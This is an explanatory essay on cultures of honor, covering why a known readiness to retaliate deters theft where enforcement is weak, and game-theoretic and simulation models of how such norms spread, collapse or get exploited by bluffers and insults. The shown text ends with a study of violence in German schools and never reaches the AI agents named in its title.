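# Cultures of honor: retaliation under weak enforcement, and whether AI agents would develop it

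## What a culture of honor is, and the problem that retaliation solves

A culture of honor is a set of norms under which a person's standing depends on being known as ready to answer wrongs and insults with force. Anthropologists described such norms in Greek and Spanish villages in the 1960s. The psychologists Nisbett and Cohen (1996), in *Culture Of Honor*, later used the idea to explain why white men in the American South killed one another in quarrels more often than white men in the North did. Cross and Üskül (2022), in *The Pursuit of Honor*, also place cultures of honor in North Africa, Latin America and parts of South Asia, and make a case study of Turkey, whose language has at least seven words for aspects of honor. Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, add the Pashtun, the Turkana of East Africa, the Montenegrins and American prison gangs. The label may be too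 broad. Vignoles and colleagues set out to measure how prevalent honor is in the Mediterranean societies usually described this way.

### Three marks

In a culture of honor, a man's standing depends on other people knowing that he is ready to fight. The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, in *Honor and Social Status in Andalusia*, distinguished honor felt, honor claimed and honor paid, and only honor paid comes from other people. A man gains no standing from courage that nobody has heard of, or from random violence. Thrasher and Handfield describe the quality valued in men as reliability, which means using force when, and only when, the norms call for it. They remark that a mad dog is at least as dangerous to such a society as a coward. Prison gangs forbid their members unauthorized fights for this reason.

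A second mark of a culture of honor is that an unanswered insult lowers a person's standing. According to The Conversation's *Honour and violence in Europe through the ages*, an insult in old Europe counted as much as an attack. Nisbett and Cohen, quoted in The Ethics Centre's *The dark side of honour*, explain that an insult implies its target is weak enough to bully. In laboratory experiments, insulted American southerners showed more signs of aggression than insulted northerners. The loss of standing is also hard to repair. Manuel el Conde, a farming expert in the Andalusian town Pitt-Rivers studied, liked to boast that he had little fortune but had something worth more, his honor. Pitt-Rivers took from these boasts that lost honor does not come back. The town ridiculed the deceived husband and spared the adulterer, because the husband had failed to defend what was his.

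Finally, revenge is a private duty, and an appeal to the law does not discharge it. Scottish settlers brought to the American South a rule that historians call *lex talionis*, under which a good man who was wronged had to punish the wrongdoer himself. According to an online *Book Review* of the philosopher Tamler Sommers's *Why Honor Matters*, honor cultures widely regard it as shameful to bring in a third party such as the police. The sociologists Campbell and Manning, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Honor, Dignity, and Victimhood*, add that neighbors shun the person who fails to take vengeance rather than the avenger. In the Andalusian town that Pitt-Rivers describes, couples who met opposition from the girl's father would run away for a night, as happened at least six times in one year. The father could then regain his honor only by accepting the marriage. One father, a well-to-do farmer,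 instead had the young man arrested and jailed, which Pitt-Rivers records as a failure to react in the expected way.

"Private" here means outside the state, not necessarily individual. Broadstreet's *Revenge* explains that in tribal societies, a kinsman may avenge the victim by retaliating against the wrongdoer or one of the wrongdoer's kinsmen.

These marks describe norms, which people accept to different degrees. In *Within- and between-culture variation*, Leung and Cohen (2011) ran two experiments with participants from different cultures and found that the type of person most likely to act helpfully and honestly in one culture was the least likely to do so in another. An observer can therefore infer little from whether a person endorses an ideal of honor without knowing which culture the person is endorsing or rejecting.

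### Neighboring ideas

Many English speakers use "honor" to mean honesty. A reader who commented on the review of Sommers's book had grown up with that sense: doing right regardless of the consequences and keeping one's word. The two senses overlap, but a man can be known for never letting a slight pass without being known for fair dealing. Pitt-Rivers lists honesty and loyalty among the virtues that make up a good name, and the townspeople he studied counted habitual petty thieves among the "shameless ones". But he treats the concern for precedence and the courage that goes with it as morally neutral, since a man can use courage for good or bad ends.

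Leung and Cohen contrast honor with two other ways of deciding what a person is worth. In a dignity culture, which they associate with societies of western European heritage, worth is inherent, so an insult cannot take it away. Cross and Üskül connect this with law, since people can do without a reputation for retaliation where courts protect their rights and possessions. They may still respond to an offense, typically by quietly ending their dealings with the offender. In a face culture, which Leung and Cohen associate with East Asia, worth depends on others, as it does under honor. A person keeps it by filling a role properly and preserving harmony, and when someone gives offense, the group or a person of higher rank does the punishing. These are ideal types, and Cross and Üskül say the dignity type holds "at least theoretically". The comparison still shows that courts or a group's own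 hierarchy can punish wrongs in place of private revenge.

A culture of honor is easily confused with the feuds it can produce. In a feud, two families or clans take turns at revenge. Thrasher and Handfield argue that the sides alternate because each attack leaves only one of them with a reputation to repair, and so with a reason to strike next. The violence can therefore continue for years without growing into open war. A culture of honor can also be fairly quiet. According to Broadstreet, the sociologist Roger Gould examined court records from Corsica, a society famous for its vendettas, and found that acts of revenge were rare. If the threat of revenge works, few people will have to carry it out, so a low killing rate is poor evidence that the norm is absent.

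Honor killing within a family is a different practice from revenge. Thrasher and Handfield distinguish revenge norms, which target an outsider who did wrong, from purification norms, which target a member of the group, almost always a woman whose relatives accuse her of breaking sexual rules. Both treat a stain on the family's standing as calling for violence. But deterring theft cannot explain purification norms, because killing a daughter does not show raiders that her father will defend his cattle. The account that follows concerns revenge.

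### The raid

Suppose an owner holds goods worth 10, and a raider decides whether to take them. If the raid happens, the owner can yield or retaliate. If he retaliates, he loses a further 4 in effort and risk, and the raider loses 25. Retaliation does not bring the goods back. If it did, the owner would gain 10 and lose only 4, so he would have reason to retaliate without a code of honor. Cross and Üskül describe why herders often could not recover stolen animals. By the time word reached an officer of the law, a day's journey or more away, the thieves had rebranded the animals, butchered them or hidden them somewhere remote.

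| What happens | Raider | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No raid | 0 | 0 |
| Raid, owner yields | +10 | −10 |
| Raid, owner retaliates | −15 | −14 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting with the last move. Once the goods are gone, the owner loses 10 if he yields and 14 if he retaliates, so he does better to yield. The raider can work this out in advance, so he expects to gain 10, and he raids. An oath to hunt down any thief would not change these payoffs. The owner's threat is not credible, meaning that he would have no reason to carry it out when the time came, even though he could inflict a loss two and a half times the value of what was stolen.

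If the owner is instead an avenger, he always retaliates after a raid, whatever he loses by it. A raider who knows this expects to lose 15 by raiding and nothing by staying at home, so he stays at home. The avenger keeps his goods and never has to fight, while a yielder, who never retaliates, loses 10. Being an avenger is therefore worth 10, provided that the raider knows about it, even though retaliating looks foolish when the time comes. If the raider does not know, the avenger ends up with −14, which is worse than the yielder's −10. This is why the definition of a culture of honor includes a *known* readiness to retaliate.

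The threat of retaliation can deter a raider even if he isn't certain his victim will carry it out. If he puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, his expected gain from a raid is 10 − 25*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 0.4.

An owner who faces several raids would sensibly accept a loss of 4 today to save 10 tomorrow, but retaliation can't save him that 10 if everyone knows which raid is the last. He will yield to the last raid because he has no future left to protect. Retaliating against the raid before it then gains him nothing, so he yields to that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier raid. Thrasher and Handfield credit this puzzle to the economist Reinhard Selten, who posed it in 1978 about a firm fighting off competitors. They take their answer from a model that the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson published in 1982. The model assumes a small chance that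 the owner really is an avenger, which lets a yielder pass for one. If he fights, raiders remain unsure of him, but if he gives way once, they know he is a yielder and will come back at every opportunity.

With the numbers of the raid, that model shows that a small chance of facing a true avenger can deter a raider when more raids are to come. Suppose a different raider comes each time and all of them hear what happened before. The last raider stays away only if he thinks the chance that the owner is a true avenger is above 0.4. With two raids to come, a chance above 0.16 deters the first raider, and with three, a chance above 0.064 is enough, because yielders may also fight to protect their reputations. Thrasher and Handfield conclude that being honorable, in this model, means not yet having been proven weak. This fits ethnographers' reports that nearly everyone in an honor society counts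 as honorable and that a single surrender can ruin a man.

Other people's contempt can also make an owner's threat to retaliate credible. Suppose neighbors despise an owner who yields, and their contempt lowers his payoff by more than 4, through lost allies or marriages, for example. He then does better to retaliate even after the goods are gone, whether or not he has a taste for fighting. Thrasher and Handfield cite ethnographic evidence that men sometimes take revenge reluctantly, to escape shame, and that Pathan tribesmen in Afghanistan so thoroughly ostracize anyone who breaks the code that he can hardly function in tribal society. This explanation is incomplete, because the neighbors must also have a reason to despise him. The raid game also doesn't explain how avengers became common in the first place, which Nowak and colleagues (2016) studied with simulated populations in *The Evolutionary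 Basis of Honor Cultures*.

### Four claims about herders

Nisbett and Cohen's account of where such norms come from is a chain of four claims, and each could fail while the others held.

1. *Herds are easy to steal.* A farmer's field stays where it is, while a herder's wealth can walk away in a night. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2021), in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, who tested the account on data from around the world, put the herder's exposure down to livestock being both valuable and mobile. Nisbett himself did not trace everything to herds. In The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, he names a second and earlier source of southern violence, the English cavaliers of the seventeenth century, who brought with them a medieval ideal of knightly honor.

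2. *Where no authority protects them, owners must protect themselves.* Herding country is often rugged and thinly settled, which makes it hard to police. The step from there to private revenge is shorter on paper than in life, since neighbors could also refuse to deal with known thieves. Broadstreet, drawing on a game-theoretic model, argues that a group can keep its members cooperating in this way without any retaliation, so that weak enforcement is only one of several conditions a culture of honor needs.

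3. *A reputation for revenge deters.* In Nisbett and Cohen's words, "a stance of aggressiveness and willingness to kill" announces that a herder will defend his animals. The raid game supports this if word of the reputation reaches raiders and if revenge costs them more than the goods are worth. It leaves out two things that might spoil the result. A dead raider has brothers, and if they strike back, the owner's 4 is a serious underestimate. And where a man gains standing by making another back down, as the review of Sommers's book describes, a name for toughness may attract some challengers as well as keep thieves away.

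4. *The norm outlives its cause.* Most white southerners today do not herd cattle, and they have police. Nisbett and Cohen hold that the norms of the first settlers survived anyway. Cohen (1998), in *Culture, Social Organization, and Patterns of Violence*, warned that the reasons a culture of honor arose may be quite different from the reasons people keep it up now. Evidence that herders once needed a name for revenge would not, then, explain why a man in a Texas bar still wants one.

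## How a readiness to retaliate can spread

An owner benefits from being a known avenger, but the disposition won't spread to his neighbors unless some process passes it on. Avengers must also do better than yielders while they are still rare, or become common in some other way before their advantage appears. Both conditions depend on how well raiders can tell avengers from yielders.

### Inheriting, copying and cultivating

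Selection here means any process that makes a disposition more common because it brings higher payoffs. It could work through genes. If avengers raised more children, and the children inherited their readiness to retaliate, avengers would become more common over many generations. In *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, the philosopher Linquist describes another genetic account, from the psychologist Todd Shackelford, in which everyone inherits the same mechanism for guarding a reputation and local conditions set how easily it triggers violence. If so, a people who took up herding should soon become quick to take offense, because nobody would have to learn the behavior. Linquist could not test this because his ethnographic records did not cover peoples who had recently changed their way of life.

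People also learn from one another to retaliate. Among the Chukchee of Siberia and the Maasai of East Africa, according to the ethnographies Linquist collected, adults encourage aggression in children, and young men train in mock raids that occasionally turn violent. But the Saami herders of Scandinavia spanked their children for fighting, though accounts of the Saami are full of quarrels. Linquist takes this variation as a sign that parents pass on their attitudes and that herding alone does not produce them. The evidence is thin, because only 95 of his excerpts clearly described parents' attitudes toward aggression and the Saami reports come from a single source.

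Game theorists model biological and cultural evolution differently. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, explain that in biological models a type's share of the population usually grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In their cultural model, a person who earned π compares themselves with a neighbor who earned π′ and adopts the neighbor's behavior with probability 1/(1 + e^(*s*(π − π′))), where *s* measures how much payoffs count. With *s* at 0.5, someone who lost 14 copies a neighbor who lost 10 with probability 0.88. The reverse has probability 0.12, so people sometimes copy a less successful neighbor. They also occasionally try something that nobody around them is doing, which De and colleagues treat as far more frequent in culture than mutation is in biology.

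Finally, a man can set out to make himself feared. Unlike an imitator, who copies whoever did well last year, he can look ahead. But calculation alone gives him no reason to retaliate after the last raid, when there are no later raids to deter. The economist Robert Frank, whose argument Linquist summarizes, proposed that emotion solves this problem. A person who cannot restrain his anger will retaliate even when it harms him, and those who have seen his temper leave him alone. Cultivating a reputation may therefore work best for someone who already has the temper or acquires it along the way.

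### A population of owners

The raid game extends to a population in which some owners are avengers and the rest are yielders. The round numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them among real herders. Each owner meets one raider per period. With probability *q*, called recognition, the raider knows the owner's type, so he robs a yielder and leaves an avenger alone. Otherwise he knows only the share of avengers in the population, which is his chance of meeting retaliation. He raids if that share is below 40%, the point at which a raid stops being worthwhile.

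When avengers are rare, a yielder loses 10 every period, whether or not the raider recognizes him. An avenger loses nothing if the raider recognizes him and 14 if not, so he loses 14(1 − *q*) on average, where *q* is the probability of recognition. This is less than the yielder's loss when *q* is above 0.29. If raiders recognize owners half the time, an avenger loses 7 on average against the yielder's 10, so avengers can spread even when they start out rare.

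| Share of avengers | Avenger's average loss | Yielder's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 14(1 − *q*) | 10 |
| Above 40% | 0 | 10*q* |

When raiders have only a 0.2 chance of recognizing an owner's type, a rare avenger loses 11.2 and does worse than his neighbors. But once avengers make up more than 40% of owners, raiders who cannot tell the types apart stay home. An avenger then loses nothing, while a yielder still loses 2 on average to the raiders who recognize him. Avengers therefore spread if they start above 40% and decline if they start below it. Two valleys with the same herds and the same distance from the nearest court could end up with different types of owner if one began with 35% avengers and the other with 45%.

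A large population is unlikely to cross that line by accident, but a small one might. The FulBe Mare'en, cattle herders in Cameroon whom Linquist describes, live in camps of three to twenty families. In a camp of five owners, three avengers are enough to cross it if raiders judge the camp by its own reputation and not by that of the whole people.

Yielders also benefit from living among avengers. When avengers make up more than 40% of the population and recognition is 0.2, four in five raiders leave a yielder alone because they can't tell whether he would retaliate and won't risk it. He gets most of the protection without having to fight, so the avenger's advantage over him is small. This matters as soon as being an avenger has some disadvantage of its own.

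### Striking the wrong man

One such loss comes from mistaken retaliation. A cow wanders off, and its owner wrongly blames a neighbor and attacks him. Let *m* be an avenger's average loss per period from such mistakes, counting injuries and lost friendships; yielders never have this loss.

In a population of avengers, raiders mostly stay at home, so an avenger loses only *m*, through mistakes, while a yielder loses 10*q*. Yielders therefore spread whenever *m* is greater than 10*q*. If *q* is 0.2 and *m* is 3, the avenger loses 3 and the yielder 2. As yielders multiply, the share of avengers eventually drops below 40% and the raids resume. Avengers still do worse, because raiders fail to recognize them four times in five, so an avenger now loses 14.2 and a yielder 10. The population ends up yielding, and raiders rob everyone.

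When *m* is 3, avengers who are already common can persist if recognition is above 0.3, but rare avengers can spread only if it is above 0.5. Between those values, the outcome depends on how common avengers are at the start. Avengers always need better recognition to spread when rare than to persist when common, because the first avengers have to survive raids by people who have never heard of them.

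Biologists reached a comparable result with the hawk–dove game, which involves no recognition. Two animals contest a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with each other and give way to hawks. The stable outcome of the classic game is a mixture of hawks and doves. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* describes a version with a retaliator, which behaves like a dove until it meets a hawk and then fights. Against doves and other retaliators, it earns the same as a dove. Against a hawk, it earns half the difference between the value of the resource and the cost of fighting. This is a loss when the cost exceeds the value, whereas a dove loses nothing. Hawks that cannot tell retaliators from doves have no reason to spare them, so retaliators bear the losses from fighting without deterring anyone.

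### Raiders who must pay to find out

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021), players choose whether to seek information. They meet in random pairs and play a game much like the raid, in which one can respect or take what the other holds. Before deciding, the would-be taker can give up a little of his payoff to learn whether the holder has a reputation for being tough or weak. He can always respect, always take, or check first and take only from the weak. Holders can fight every time, never, or with any probability in between.

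In the raid game, suppose that finding out whether an owner is an avenger lowers a raider's payoff by 1. If fewer than one in fifteen owners are avengers, checking isn't worthwhile because he would rarely avoid a fight by it. If fewer than one in ten are yielders, it isn't worthwhile because he would rarely find anyone worth robbing. He therefore checks only when avengers make up between about 7% and 90% of owners. In that range avengers lose nothing and yielders lose 10, so avengers spread fast. Below 7%, raiders have no reason to check and simply raid, so a lone avenger loses 14, as a stranger would, even if they could easily find out about him.

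When more than 90% of owners are avengers, raiders neither check nor raid, so avengers and yielders do equally well. The share of avengers could then fall unnoticed until there were enough yielders to make checking worthwhile again.

Berger and De Silva prove that their game has only one evolutionarily stable state, meaning one that a few newcomers playing differently can never upset. In that state, everyone takes others' property and yields their own. They also followed populations over time as individuals occasionally switched to whatever strategy did best against the current mix. Populations that began close to the stable state stayed there, while the others moved to a state in which nearly all respect property and most holders would fight for it. Few starting points led to taking and yielding when getting information reduced a player's payoff much less than fighting did. Players who checked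 reputations had disappeared by the end, but deterrence had depended on them earlier because they made fighting worthwhile.

The outcome also depended on what a checker learned. In the successful case, he learned only what the holder did the last time someone took from him. When checkers could see a long record, holders settled on fighting just often enough to make taking unattractive, which in the raid game would be 40% of the time. Because all holders then behaved alike, checking revealed nothing useful and checkers died out. Holders lost their reason to fight, and taking became universal. It seems unlikely that a real shepherd would avenge exactly two offenses in five. Villagers probably follow something closer to the last-action rule, mainly remembering whether a man gave way.

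### Honor and aggression in a simulated world

These models keep the number of raiders constant and let only their tactics change. Linquist reports that an earlier formal treatment, McElreath's *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (2003), showed how reputation can be important to reproductive success where wealth is easy to steal and the law offers no remedy. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, Nowak and colleagues also let the aggressors multiply or die out.

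The simulated people occupy a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, and each is linked to 48 neighbors and, on average, one distant acquaintance. A quarter of them start with each of four strategies. Aggressive agents attack those who look weaker. Honor agents always fight back, even against a stronger opponent. Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise surrender, and "interest" agents call the police. Each agent needs strength to survive and loses it in fights. Others can see only its reputation, which rises when it stands up to a challenge, even if it loses the fight. Its reputation falls when it surrenders and falls further when it calls the police. When an agent dies, a newcomer usually takes over the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts, so the process resembles imitation more than inheritance.

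Nowak and colleagues varied how often the police came when called and how much strength an agent needed to stay alive. They ran ten 50,000-step simulations for each of 5,500 combinations and averaged the results from the steps after 20,000. Even in very harsh environments, honor agents survived in large numbers only where the police were unreliable.

When the police came only 5% of the time, no strategy won permanently. Aggressive agents spread first, at the expense of those who surrendered or called for help. Clusters of honor agents then formed along the edges of the aggressive territory and pushed into it. Once the aggressors were almost gone, rational agents began to replace the honor agents, probably because declining hopeless fights works better when few agents are picking fights. With few honor agents left to hold it back, aggression returned. Nowak and colleagues compare the honor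 agents to foxes and the aggressive agents to rabbits, since the number of predators rises and falls a little behind the number of prey. But the comparison leaves out the rational agents, without whom the cycle would not repeat. The simulation also needs a trickle of newcomers with randomly chosen strategies, which keeps any type from disappearing permanently.

The raid game has no such cycle. Once raiders stay at home, its avengers lose nothing by being ready to retaliate, unless they make mistakes, and its raiders are always ready to attack if the avengers weaken. In the simulation, the danger comes and goes, and readiness to fight follows it. That seems more realistic, although the published plot of the cycle comes from a single run.

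Nowak and colleagues also removed parts of their model to test their effects. Without honor agents, only aggressive agents survived under weak policing. When they instead froze every honor agent's reputation at its initial level, so that standing up to an attacker no longer frightened the next one, honor agents nearly disappeared and aggressive agents took over. Freezing reputations is the simulation's counterpart to low recognition, and as in the raid game, a willingness to fight was worthless if others could not learn of it. The freezing experiment is also the most informative one. The model assumes that reputation wards off attackers, so it is unsurprising that honor agents deterred aggression.

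### Opportunists and the critical mass

Some of the same researchers later asked which other types of agent the avengers depend on. In *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (2022), Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues gave agents two independent tendencies, one to cooperate and one to punish. "Honorables" do both. "Trusters" cooperate and never punish, while "Exploitive Egoists" cheat and punish anyone who crosses them. "Opportunists" have neither tendency. They cheat partners who won't retaliate, and cooperate with those who will just enough to avoid being punished.

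An Honorable who meets an Egoist ends up in a feud, the worst outcome in the game, while a Truster who meets one is only cheated. Trusters and Honorables do equally well with cooperative partners. If these were the only types, Trusters would always do at least as well as Honorables, and a readiness to punish could only hurt. But Honorables do better than Trusters against Opportunists, who cheat Trusters but give Honorables something out of fear.

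Hernandez and colleagues started with 4,800 agents in equal groups and let them gain or lose resources, reproduce and die for 30,000 turns. They repeated this 1,000 times with randomly drawn payoffs and error rates. The gain from cheating was always larger than the gain from cooperating, and the punishment was larger than both. The table gives each group's average percentage of the final population.

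| Starting population | Honorables | Trusters | Egoists | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four in equal numbers | 40.5 | 19.1 | 7.3 | 32.7 |
| No Opportunists | 3.5 | 78.6 | 16.8 | – |
| No Honorables | – | 0.0 | 27.6 | 70.6 |
| Opportunists at 1% | 40 | 22 | 5 | 33 |

A programmer who rewrote the simulation from its description alone got almost the same figures for four equal groups. But in many runs some types died out, and the standard deviation for Honorables was 37 percentage points, so the 40.5% averages very different outcomes and does not describe a typical run.

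In the raid example, fear can stop an Opportunist but not an Egoist. Avengers do well where many people would steal if it were safe. Surprisingly few Opportunists are needed at the start, since a population that began with 1% ended up looking like one that began with 25%. Hernandez and colleagues also found that Honorables did slightly better where cheating brought larger gains and did more harm to its victims, as the herding account would predict. This happened indirectly, because cheats ruined the Trusters and Honorables took their place.

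Honorables also need a minimum number to succeed. When the researchers drew the starting shares at random, Honorables finished behind the Opportunists if they began at 12% of the population or less, and overtook them only if they began at 17 to 21% or more. The raid game's threshold is higher, at 40%, mainly because the two models make different assumptions about what others know. Opportunists in the simulation always act as if they know whom they are dealing with, while the raid game's threshold applies only when raiders usually don't know. The exact percentage therefore means little, but in both models a handful of avengers may fail to spread where a larger group would take over. Hernandez and colleagues connect this to the work of historians who trace the honor culture of the American back country to settlers from the war-torn border between England and Scotland. On this view, the settlers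 mattered because they arrived together and in sufficient numbers.

Social ties can help retaliation spread even when few people retaliate. De and colleagues describe simulations of third-party punishment, in which a bystander gives up some of their own payoff to punish someone who has cheated another person. Neighbors could see who punished. Punishers spread when people dealt with a small circle and rarely moved away, because a cluster of punishers made its own neighborhood cooperative and benefited from that cooperation. When people had many acquaintances or moved often, this advantage faded. The simulated bystanders were not avenging wrongs done to themselves, but avengers would also benefit from living among people they had frightened and would meet again.

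### Bluffers

All of this assumes that raiders can reliably tell avengers from yielders. Suppose avengers carry a knife at the belt, and yielders begin to carry one too. A raider who sees a knife now has to guess whether its owner would use it. He stays away as long as more than 40% of knife-carriers are avengers, so the knife can still deter raiders when more than half of its carriers are bluffing. Bluffers do at least as well as avengers, and better if raiders sometimes attack anyway, because a bluffer then loses 10 and an avenger 14. Bluffers therefore multiply until the knife deters nobody. Avengers could not last if raiders recognized them only by signs that yielders could copy without loss.

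A record of past conduct is harder to fake than a signal like carrying a knife. Over two raids, a bluffer whose surrender becomes known loses 20, while an avenger who fights the first raider and so deters the next loses only 14. But a record exposes bluffers only if someone tests them, and in a peaceful place few people will. Berger and De Silva call a tough reputation "sticky" for this reason. Someone who fought once but probably wouldn't again can keep the reputation until a player who takes from everyone comes along. A few bluffers therefore do little harm where word travels, though they are least likely to be exposed where deterrence has worked best.

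A man can be honest about his willingness to fight while overstating his strength. The honor agents in the simulation by Nowak and colleagues do something like this, since their reputation can exceed their actual strength. Their opponents are wrong to expect defeat but right to expect a fight, which harms the winner too. Real people also seem to use such information. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes an experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues in which participants repeatedly played a variant of the hawk–dove game. A reputation for fighting ability eventually reduced conflict, a result that depends heavily on the reputation being credible.

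Bluffing may have less effect on the amount of violence than on who benefits from it. In the simulated contests of *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, males were about equally ready to escalate whether or not their signals were honest, because their readiness depended mainly on what was at stake and how much a male would suffer by losing. Those males were fighting over a resource, however, while an avenger has already lost his, so his only benefit from fighting is that others believe his threats.

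### Raiders who do not back down

If selection can produce owners who always retaliate, it might also produce stubborn raiders, who always raid. Where avengers are common and nearly every other raider stays at home, an avenger loses 14 whenever a stubborn raider turns up. A yielder loses 10 to a stubborn raider and another 10 to any ordinary raider who recognizes him. If the chance of recognition is 0.2, avengers still do better than yielders as long as fewer than a third of raiders are stubborn. If raiders always recognized owners, the limit would be about 71%.

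Stubborn raiders would have trouble becoming that common. Each loses 15 on every raid against an avenger, while an ordinary raider in the same place loses nothing. Stubbornness helps only if it makes the other side give in, which an avenger by definition does not do. But it works very well against bluffers. If fewer than 40% of the owners who look dangerous really are, a raider who ignores appearances comes out ahead, so as bluffing spreads, stubborn raiders can too. Similarly, Hernandez and colleagues' Egoists, whom no threat deters, ended at 7.3% with Honorables in the population and at 27.6% without them.

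A raider may also take on a dangerous man because people are watching. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* adds onlookers to the hawk–dove game. Onlookers remember which animal was aggressive and avoid it later, so an animal has more to gain from aggression than it would in private. Aggression and serious fights were both generally more frequent than in the same game without onlookers. Among distantly related animals, there were fewer serious fights than the level of aggression would suggest, because onlookers avoided aggressive opponents. The reputation that protects an owner can therefore also reward an attacker. The raid game leaves this out, since its raiders gain only the goods.

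How far this undermines deterrence depends on whom the attacker picks. *Honor in the Wild* (Windzio and Baier, 2023), a study of violence in schools, uses the "prober-retaliator" from a 1973 model by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. The prober-retaliator fights back when attacked and also challenges people he assumes to be weaker, to raise his standing. Windzio and Baier argue that such probing becomes less attractive as honor spreads, because more of the people he might probe would hit back. They still expect more violence overall where honor is widespread, though each additional honor-minded person adds less.

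Feuds also raise the level of recognition a rare avenger needs. If the raider's brothers strike back and the expected loss from retaliating rises from 4 to 12, that threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.55. Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let the severity of punishment vary freely over 3,000 further runs. Where punishment was harsher, fewer agents both cooperated and punished, because they lost more in feuds, and Opportunists took their place.

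## Why insults are answered as if they were thefts

The owners and raiders described so far fight over goods. In cultures of honor, many fights begin with an insult, which takes nothing that the target could win back. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues report in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996) that about half of American homicides with a known cause seem to start with an argument or conflict, often a petty one. They quote a Dallas detective who had worked on cases that began over a 10-cent record on a jukebox or a one-dollar gambling debt.

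The raid game helps explain this. Once the goods are gone, an owner who retaliates can gain only a reputation. A man who has just been called a coward faces the same choice, except that he has lost no goods. If a fight would lose him 4 and a raid would lose him 10, he does better to fight, however small the insult, whenever giving way would raise his chance of being raided by more than 0.4.

Onlookers learn something from a man's silence after an insult only if they expect braver men to respond. Either custom, fighting over insults or ignoring them, can therefore sustain itself. In a town where nobody fights over words, ignoring an insult reveals nothing, so nobody has a reason to fight over one. Where most men do fight, a man who ignores an insult seems less brave than the others, which gives him a reason to fight.

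### Testing a stranger

An insult can also help a raider find out which owners would fight back. Suppose 60% of owners would retaliate after a raid and the raider cannot tell which ones. If he gains 10 from an owner who yields and loses 15 to one who retaliates, he expects to lose 5 per raid, so he doesn't raid. But he could insult an owner first and raid him only if he lets the insult pass. If the raider loses only 5 in a fight over an insult, he now expects to gain 1. With these numbers, raiding blindly is worthwhile only if fewer than 40% of owners would fight, while insulting them first is worthwhile if fewer than two-thirds would.

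Prisoners use this kind of test. Thrasher and Handfield cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who found that inmates test newcomers with relatively small violations or assaults. Newcomers have no local record, and their responses sort them into what Gambetta calls "fighters and passive victims". A small provocation suits the purpose because the tester risks less if the newcomer turns out to be a fighter.

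But yielders can work out what the test is for. A yielder who expects to lose 10 if he gives way is better off fighting over the insult and losing 4. If every yielder does this, the raider gets a fight from everyone and learns nothing. The test separates the two types only if some men fear a fight more than a robbery, or don't see the robbery coming. In Thrasher and Handfield's model, too, yielders fight to pass for avengers until few raids remain. Many men who fight over trifles may therefore have no taste for fighting.

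If an honorable man is one who has not yet shown weakness, men can lose their honor but few can regain it. Thrasher and Handfield connect this with the historian William Miller's description of medieval Iceland, where the total amount of honor seemed constant at best and men thought themselves lesser than their great-grandfathers. A great-grandfather keeps the reputation he died with because he can no longer be tested.

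### Deterring enemies and reassuring allies

Thrasher and Handfield argue that revenge norms and purification norms solve different problems. Revenge norms solve the problem of deterrence, which the owner also faces. A family has a further difficulty, because all its members benefit from a feared name but only the one who fights risks his life. Norms that shame a reluctant brother or son help the family overcome this. They also make the family more dangerous to attack, since outsiders know that someone will retaliate. Thrasher and Handfield suggest that this feedback may explain why commitments to revenge are so rigid.

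Purification norms, which direct violence at a member of one's own group, solve an assurance problem. A family looking for a bride cannot easily tell whether another family follows the local rules of chastity. After a scandal about one daughter, it may refuse a match with any of her sisters or cousins. Thrasher and Handfield argue that the violence can restore confidence in the daughter's family because a family expecting more scandals would not find it worthwhile.

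Suppose a marriage is worth 1 to a family that expects no further scandal, but only 0.6 to a family that does, because the marriage may later collapse. If publicly punishing the accused woman lowers her family's payoff by 0.8, the first family still gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. Only the first will punish, so prospective in-laws can treat the punishment as evidence that the family expects no further scandal. Game theorists call this a costly signal. It works here only if the loss is between 0.6 and 1. If future scandals were unlikely to come to light, the marriage might be worth 0.95 to the second family, and only a loss between 0.95 and 1 would tell the two apart. Thrasher and Handfield therefore suggest that stronger privacy rights, for example against the "virginity testing" reported in Turkey, might make honor violence less worthwhile.

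Most killers seek publicity in their community, which supports this account because they would not need publicity if they only wanted to frighten other women in the family. But some families hide a transgression instead of punishing it, and Thrasher and Handfield concede that nobody knows how typical the killings are. The payoffs also count only the family's interests, so the woman's death appears in them only as a loss to her relatives.

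European duels looked like revenge, since a man fought whoever had insulted him, but the aristocrats who fought them lived in countries with fairly secure property rights and had little need to deter thieves. Thrasher and Handfield adopt an explanation by the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed, who treat dueling as a screening device. Men who declined a duel lost their place in politics, and well-connected men had more reason to risk death because political patronage was worth more to them than to outsiders. This would explain why a trivial insult was enough to start a duel, and why duelists used inaccurate weapons, which left the outcome largely to chance. It also fits the decline of dueling when officials began to win posts by merit.

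Calling the duel purification stretches the term, because a duelist attacks an opponent, not a member of his own family. But the example shows that a man may answer an insult with violence to impress future allies, even when no potential thief is watching. A strong reaction to an insult therefore does not by itself show that people are protecting their property.

### Probing in the classroom

Windzio and Baier studied German schools, where teachers cannot fully supervise the corridors and playgrounds, to find out whether widespread honor norms discourage people from testing those who seem weaker. They used surveys from 2013, 2015 and 2017 of 26,284 pupils, about 15 years old, in 1,365 classes in Lower Saxony. Pupils rated statements such as "A real man is willing to strike if someone speaks ill of his family." They also reported whether, in the previous semester, they had deliberately hit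 or kicked another pupil or extorted money or things. About 16% said they had.

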